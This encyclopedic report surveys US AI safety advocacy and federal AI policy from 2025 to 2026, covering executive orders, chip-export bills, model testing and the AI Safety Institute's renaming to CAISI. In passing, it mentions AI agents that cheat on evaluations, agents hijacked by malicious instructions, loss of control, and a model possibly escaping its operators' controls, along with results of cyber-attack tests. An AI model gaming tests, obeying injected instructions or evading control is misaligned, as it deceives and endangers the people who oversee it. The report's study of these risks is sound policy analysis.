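# AI safety advocacy in the United States after the 2024 election

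## The federal turn of 2025 and the groups that had to respond

AI safety advocacy is the work of persuading lawmakers, officials and the public to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include people using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop it. Safety groups are organizations with this advocacy as their main aim. Most are small nonprofits, separate from AI companies and general consumer groups. They focus on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and on frontier developers, the companies that build them.

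Before 2025 the main federal measure on the risks of AI was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Congress had passed no comparable law, and states had begun to act in its place. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) called them "regulators of first resort". California's legislature went furthest by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to avoid causing catastrophic harm, write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 but argued that California might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

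In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order. His administration and the 2025–2026 Congress, in which Republicans held both chambers, set out to remove rules on AI. Safety groups had to change where they worked, how they argued and whom they worked with.

### What the 2023 order required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so it must rest on powers Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defense, to impose requirements on AI companies. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from every company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk (Federal Register, 2023).

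Companies had to report their current and planned training of such models and the security measures around it. They also had to report who held each model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how the holders protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

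Until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, the duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power if a cluster could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

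A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day without a license, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop the release.

### Revocation and the new policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (White House, 2025). That order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, according to the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Because the AI order was one of so many, its revocation is weak evidence of what the new administration thought about testing AI models in particular.

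Executive Order 14179 followed three days later. It made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, but it placed no duties on developers.

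The order left some things open and did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing office, by name. The department renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The plan was therefore safety groups' first real chance to learn what the administration would keep.

### What the groups asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took public comments on the plan from February 6 to March 15, 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 of them on its page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The safety groups differed widely in how much they asked for and how far they adapted their comments to the new audience.

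Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) framed its comment around the administration's own phrases, "national security" and "human flourishing." Its first recommendation was to empower the AI Safety Institute to track biological and cyber risks and to evaluate foreign models such as China's DeepSeek R1. It asked for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that terrorists could not simply buy dangerous sequences. It also wanted intelligence agencies to help AI companies resist theft, and federal contracts to require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

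The Future of Life Institute changed its language more than its demands. Its comment, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, was written by Van Beek (2025), who had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. It opened with a section on protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI. In that section, the institute called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI. It also asked for a whistleblower program, state-by-state tracking of job losses, a council of religious representatives to advise on AI, and export controls on the most dangerous models with no exception for open-source release.

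The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* dealt mostly with chips and foreign rivals. The group wanted mandatory technology for verifying the location of advanced AI chips, better intelligence on other countries' AI projects, and stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. The reporting requirements would have restored part of what Trump had just revoked.

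ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) made almost no concession to the political climate. It proposed an independent regulator, led by commissioners from both parties, with power to license AI. Developers would need a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Biden threshold. Data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the Biden figure for clusters, would need a second kind of license. Companies that built applications on licensed models would need a third. The regulator would also enforce a ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in general tasks.

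### What the plan contained

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, and AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national-security risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and in checking foreign systems for back doors. The White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposed a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to improve interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and resistance to attack. It also proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen both sequences and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

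The plan includes Americans for Responsible Innovation's two leading requests, on biology and testing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund got part of what it wanted, since the plan includes intelligence collection on foreign frontier projects but only a recommendation to "explore" location checks on chips. The Future of Life Institute got a Labor Department research hub on AI and jobs, but no moratorium, off-switch mandate or whistleblower program. The plan encourages the release of open models rather than limiting it. It does not include the regulator or licenses that ControlAI wanted.

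It is fairly clear that requests to give federal agencies work, or to place conditions on recipients of federal research money, had a good chance, while requests for a binding safety duty on American frontier developers had none. It is harder to say how much the comments influenced this outcome, because with ten thousand submissions, an overlap between a request and the final text proves little.

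Policy researchers close to the safety groups still received the plan warmly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) titled its reaction "A Very Promising Start". LawAI, a legal research institute, said that federal expertise in countering chemical, biological and nuclear risks should be a bipartisan priority. Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation saw an emerging consensus between the parties on many of the plan's provisions in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*.

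Nonnecke worried most about how the plan treated the states. The White House proposed that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where state rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's own authority. In a single sentence, the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but the plan did not define "prudent" or "burdensome". Nonnecke warned that officials could use the funding rule to punish states for stronger transparency or safety laws. As Construction Dive reported, the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill earlier the same month, and the plan offered a way to pressure the states without a vote.

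### The groups and their money

A US nonprofit organized as a 501(c)(3) may lobby only to a limited extent, but its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction. Many groups therefore run one of each.

| Group | Legal form | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4), sister to the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety | Chip security, deterrence of rival states, reporting by frontier developers |
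| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(3) arms | Federal testing, biosecurity, export controls, consumer protection |
| Encode | Nonprofit with roots in youth organizing | State and federal AI safety laws, protection of young people |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) | Keeping advanced AI under human control, limits on superintelligence |
| Secure AI Project | Takes 501(c)(4) donations | Safety and transparency laws for frontier developers |
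| Alliance for Secure AI | Nonprofit | Public education on the risks of advanced AI |
| ControlAI | Nonprofit, nonpartisan by its own description | Licensing of frontier AI, a ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI US | Nonprofit, on a donors' list of 501(c)(4) options | A pause in frontier AI development, through grassroots pressure |

The groups' funding was uneven. Americans for Responsible Innovation had large grants for both of its arms from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. A donors' thread, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, described the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US as still "actively looking for funding."

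The best available estimate of spending on direct AI safety advocacy is about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of some $800 million for AI safety of all kinds. It comes from *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), written by a former staff member of the center, which closed that year. The writer said the share could be anywhere between 1 and 15 percent. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, roughly matching the likely total for all direct safety advocacy. Disclosed figures also leave out much of what companies pay for think tanks and media campaigns.

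### The dispute over advocacy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had asked for more than most groups. Its model bill would have required independent audits of frontier AI, and its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) put third-party national-security audits first among its requests to Trump. With at most ten full-time employees, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. In spring 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it had $150,000 in reserve and no funding for the rest of the year, and by September it had shut down.

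Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, although policy ideas do not reach Congress on their own. A typical congressional staffer who covers several subjects may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The former colleague who wrote about the closure thought five researchers per advocate was more realistic, and noted that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

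Funders had reasons for caution. Unsuccessful research wastes only the effort put into it, whereas clumsy advocacy can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* also cites several people who knew the funders as saying that CAIP itself was mostly to blame. They said it had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early amid disagreement over direction. Other advocacy groups had started up without visible money problems. The closure alone is therefore poor evidence of a general bias against advocacy, though the low share of funding that reaches advocates still supports part of Green-Lowe's case.

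Green-Lowe also criticized safety advocates' tactics, arguing that between 2022 and 2024 they should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every measure they backed. In Green-Lowe's view, they had tied their cause to one president by supporting the Biden order, for a reporting rule that would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. Green-Lowe said that even in 2025 Republican staffers were not hostile to the goal and were waiting for the administration to take a position.

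Defenders of the order answered that Congress had looked unlikely to act soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. They added that a company that must report bad test results has a strong reason to improve them. The revocation supports Green-Lowe's view that the order was fragile. It is much less clear that waiting for Congress would have produced a law, since by Green-Lowe's own account Congress passed almost nothing in 2023 and 2024.

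### How Congress could settle the matter

After January 2025 both sides looked to Congress, whose laws outlast a president. AI companies wanted preemption, which is federal law that overrides state law on the same matter. *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), a talk by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, described the push for preemption as one of the companies' main lobbying tactics. Preemption varies in severity. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not Congress replaces them.

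Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation, a special budget procedure, lets a simple majority pass a bill if its contents concern the budget. The other common route is to attach a measure to an unrelated must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the annual defense bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA). Few members will vote down the whole bill to block one measure.

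Congress also sets up an office or program in law through an authorization and funds it for a year through a separate appropriation. A testing office may have one without the other, so a group that wants the office to last has to lobby for both. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals for the fiscal year 2026 defense and spending bills but closed before Congress passed either.

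## Presenting AI risk as a national-security problem

Since late 2022 Congress has passed most of its successful AI law as part of the annual defense bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. A group that wants a provision in that bill has to describe AI risk as a matter of defense. After January 2025 this framing had other advantages. Advocates could name an adversary, usually China, and propose giving the work to the military, the intelligence agencies and export-control officials, whom Republicans trust more than a new regulator. They could also avoid the word "safety", which had become a liability. Weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would win the future "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios recalled in *New frontier of AI forces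 Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Safety groups and their allies used the national-security argument to call for keeping advanced chips from China, guarding models against theft and sabotage, and having the government test models for dangerous abilities.

### Keeping advanced chips from China

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to "countries of concern". Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, a conservative think tank, jointly wrote to senators in support of it. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defense bill. *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a release by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation,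 argued that American firms faced long waits for chips, because in late 2024 Nvidia had already sold about the next 12 months' supply of its newest line, Blackwell. The release did not mention catastrophic risk.

The White House opposed the bill. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration feared the bill would hurt its plan to flood world markets with American chips. Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The House never included the measure in its version of the defense bill, and negotiators left it out of the final version that December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called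 the result a major win for the company. Banks's office later claimed partial success, saying in a July 2026 release that the administration had put the bill's core principles into a January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip.

The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, would legally require the location checks that the AI Action Plan had only proposed exploring. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led it in the House from May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After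 Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill look more urgent.

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the same committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. It would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries, as it has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Before the vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the committee's Republicans a fact sheet answering the bill's opponents. The group told them the bill would support Trump's AI plan by speeding exports to allies, and that China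 had admitted it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips, as Axios reported in *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

This is direct evidence of lobbying, but the fact sheet is unlikely to have decided the outcome, since only two members voted against the bill. Members who wanted a harder line on China already had reasons to vote for it.

In July 2026 senators put both bills into a package of amendments to the next defense bill, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the push to include all three. *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, described significant opposition across the technology industry.

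On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the bills needed to join the final package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The agreed terms are:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** no sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, cut from two years in an earlier version; limits on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers; and 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips.
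- **Chip Security Act:** a Commerce Department requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** restrictions on equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their own rules.

Congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill by December 4, so these terms were not yet law. Scott and Warren questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on the day of the agreement. Scott opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized", and Warren accused Huang of putting it at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

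### Guarding models against theft and sabotage

Chip controls lose much of their value if a rival can copy the weights of a finished American model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treated this danger as part of a wider theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

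Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, through strikes on data centers. A government that expected sabotage would gain little from racing for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his coauthors called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted states to keep chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and militaries with AI.

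The defense act of December 2025 addressed the protective part of this program. Section 6601 directs the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Americans for Responsible Innovation had requested similar help. Another provision requires security standards for the Defense Department's own AI, and Kraus notes that these will become conditions of the relevant contracts. The Section 6601 guidance is not binding on developers' work outside those contracts.

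Better protection is also in tension with the theory of deterrence. If a government could make its AI projects immune to sabotage, rivals could stop a dangerous one only by open attack. Protecting model weights from terrorists is therefore a separate aim from protecting a whole project from another great power, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument supports the first much more clearly.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

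In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days after the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. On April 17 administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). It was seeking wider access to the model for itself. It also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

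By May the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The draft would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR, a lobbying firm, attributed the reversal to concerns raised by Sacks, who had by then left his job as AI adviser. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) credited industry leaders more broadly. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cited reports that Trump thought the draft would hold American companies back against Chinese models.

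Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. The text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials design classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
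3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to these partners, which may come well before public release. Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

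The 2026 framework gives government testers access to the model itself, but only to test cyber abilities and only if the company agrees. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report test results on both biological and cyber risks, though not to hand over the model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. Although the framework was voluntary, the government had not given up compulsion altogether. The report also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

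The policy institute IAPS welcomed the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien wrote that the order advanced several recommendations from the institute's recent memo, *After Mythos*. Their colleagues at the institute wanted the order's threshold to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and the ability to automate AI research. They also wanted it to apply to models that companies use only internally, since developers often use their most capable systems this way long before release. They saw no role in the order for independent evaluators, and asked for clear expectations about what a company must do with the government's findings before it releases a model further.

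### Events, advocates and industry

The release of Mythos explains the timing of the order far better than advocacy does. Safety groups had been asking for federal testing since early 2025, but the White House moved towards a review process within weeks of the model's release. The Week's *AI* listed Mythos first among three causes of the change. Public opinion probably helped too. GZERO Media pointed to voters' growing fears about jobs and anger over data centers in an election year.

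The groups may still have influenced the design. Officials under pressure tend to use existing proposals, and IAPS had one ready. But an overlap between its memo and the order does not show that officials relied on the memo. Officials could also have copied an earlier arrangement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.

The clearest evidence of outside influence concerns the industry, which helped delay the order and shorten the access window. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the delay and the softer text as signs of technology executives' "astonishing sway" over the White House. But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, called the change a "minor win" for Sacks and said that Trump had signed "practically the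 same document." The two drafts support Cooksey's claim that the text changed little. Apart from the shorter window, BGR found only one notable difference, in how the Commerce Department would take part.

### Objections to the argument

Critics fear that national-security language will intensify a race with China in which each side cuts corners to stay ahead. The bills' sponsors have given them reason to worry. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee release, Mast promoted the AI OVERWATCH Act with the line "America must win the AI arms race". China's embassy accused Washington of "weaponising" trade and technology, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that such chip restrictions would speed up China's own AI efforts.

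Supporters of chip controls reply that slowing China gives American developers more time to be careful, but none of the three chip bills requires developers to use that time for safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that the threat of sabotage should discourage governments from racing for a monopoly at all. Invoking competition with China can also work against safety measures. Trump reportedly rejected the May draft, a safety measure, because of the same competition that advocates had invoked to win Republican support. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by Kraus, similarly holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

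Another drawback of the national-security framing is secrecy. Under the June order, officials share classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order does not require them to publish the threshold. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model passed or whether the test was any good. The halt to CAISI's publications further reduced the public evidence. Defenders of secrecy can fairly answer that a detailed account of how a model breaks into banks would help criminals, and that the NSA knows more about such attacks than a civilian office does. These are reasons to withhold methods and specific flaws, but not the threshold or a broad summary of results. IAPS asked for a balance between secrecy, transparency and oversight by Congress.

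The national-security argument also tends to leave out loss of control, because it is about enemies stealing or misusing a model. The Congressional Research Service saw the June order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against external threats such as cyberattacks. Some of the resulting policy is broader. The defense act of 2025 created a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that can do most human intellectual work. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 says that AI systems adopted for national security should be "steerable, and controllable".

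Rosen also argued that the June order began to build institutions the government would need as AI advanced. Cyber tests could be a useful start, since a model that can break into well-defended networks might also be able to escape its operators' controls. But loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked. Cyber tests measure what it can do on request, and the June order does not require anyone to test its tendencies.

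## Keeping the federal testing office alive

The AI Safety Institute stayed open after Trump revoked the Biden order. The Biden administration had created the office in late 2023 within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for developers and test new models. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, saying that no other group in the US government could match the office's technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Safety groups shared her view and made keeping the office open one of their first tasks under Trump.

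The office had little protection. Congress had never authorized it in law, so a commerce secretary could close it without a vote. It gets about $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It could not require companies to submit their models for testing. Most of its staff were still on probation, typically the first year of a federal job, when an agency can dismiss people most easily.

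### The coalition behind the office

Safety groups had begun defending the office before the election, alongside companies whose models it might test. In an April 2024 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and two other groups asked Congress for the $48 million that NIST had requested for its AI work. More than 80 organizations signed the letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). The signers included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the defense contractor Palantir, but also the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In October 2024 more than 60 organizations signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the office in law, but Congress did not do so.

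Companies had their own reasons to sign, since voluntary testing gave them access to government experts without the threat of a penalty. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, later said the office's voluntary approach would promote innovation and protect national security. It urged the administration to work with Congress on funding, CIO Dive reported. This support made the office easier to defend but limited what safety groups could gain. Companies could back the office comfortably because it had no power to stop them from releasing a dangerous model.

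The groups could also point to the institute's existing security work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce the institute set up in November 2024 to test AI models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. Its first members included the Defense Department, the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Advocates who presented the office to Republicans as a security tester were therefore changing the emphasis of their case more than its substance.

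### The reported cuts of February 2025

On February 19, 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was targeting probationary workers across the government. Meyer wrote that the firings could end the institute. Neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent director to argue against the cuts.

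Safety groups responded with arguments suited to the new administration. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Green-Lowe pointed out that most NIST experts on catastrophic AI risk had only recently left the private sector. A rule aimed at new employees would remove the people the government had just recruited. Green-Lowe said that firing them would save little money and leave the country without its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Green-Lowe also appealed directly to Musk, who had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI and promised to make the company focus on safety again. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

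The institute narrowly avoided major DOGE cuts, and both parties regarded it as important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The groups' statements may have helped, but it is hard to credit the campaign with saving the office because the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was already sympathetic. At his confirmation hearing about three weeks before the reports, he had called NIST an "essential hub of knowledge" and promised a "light-touch" approach to AI standards.

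### A new name and a revised list of tasks

In May 2025 the administration was planning to call the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios reported that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. In June, Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement, listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick also criticized past "censorship and regulations". Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February and ended the institute's work on bias and disinformation.

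The American office stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers, and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its work changed as follows:

| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release, some jointly with the UK; a taskforce on weapons and cyber risks | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for risks to national security |
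| Guidance | Draft guidelines for developers | Guidelines on security; help with voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign models | Part of a general aim to stop adversaries misusing American technology | Comparisons with American models; searches for back doors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes in several countries | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

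Most of the office's technical work survived. The international network continued, though it also dropped "safety" from its name. The clearest additions to the office's work were the study of rival countries' models and the duty to resist foreign regulation.

CAISI's tests now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list does not mention loss of control, although "such as" leaves room for it, and the office has worked on related problems. Its researchers have published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and have written about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that cheat on evaluations.

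Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the renaming. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted Carson calling it a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and asking lawmakers for enough money and authority to carry it out. MacKenzie added that NIST had begun evaluating advanced AI under the first Trump administration. This framing gave Republicans a way to support the office as Trump's own work, but it also meant saying little about what the new list left out.

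### Evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models, and the office began with DeepSeek. In September it reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse and were less secure than the best American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as comparable American agents to follow malicious instructions.

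CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model the office had evaluated, but its overall abilities were about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Later results suggested a smaller gap. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese model, released in June 2026, as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 would help users develop software exploits, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

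In July, CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so one success does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

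These evaluations gave Republicans a reason to value the office that had nothing to do with regulating American companies. The results do not appear slanted against Chinese models, although the office's duty to promote American leadership could give it a reason to make them look bad. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, and found it potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The UK institute also took part in the Kimi K3 tests, which provided an outside check.

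### Directors, agreements and the reported halt to publication

By May 2026 CAISI had agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI for federal use. It had also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. CAISI still needed developers' consent to test American models before release, as it had under its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

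The office's leadership was less stable. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the office's acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the office still had none in November.

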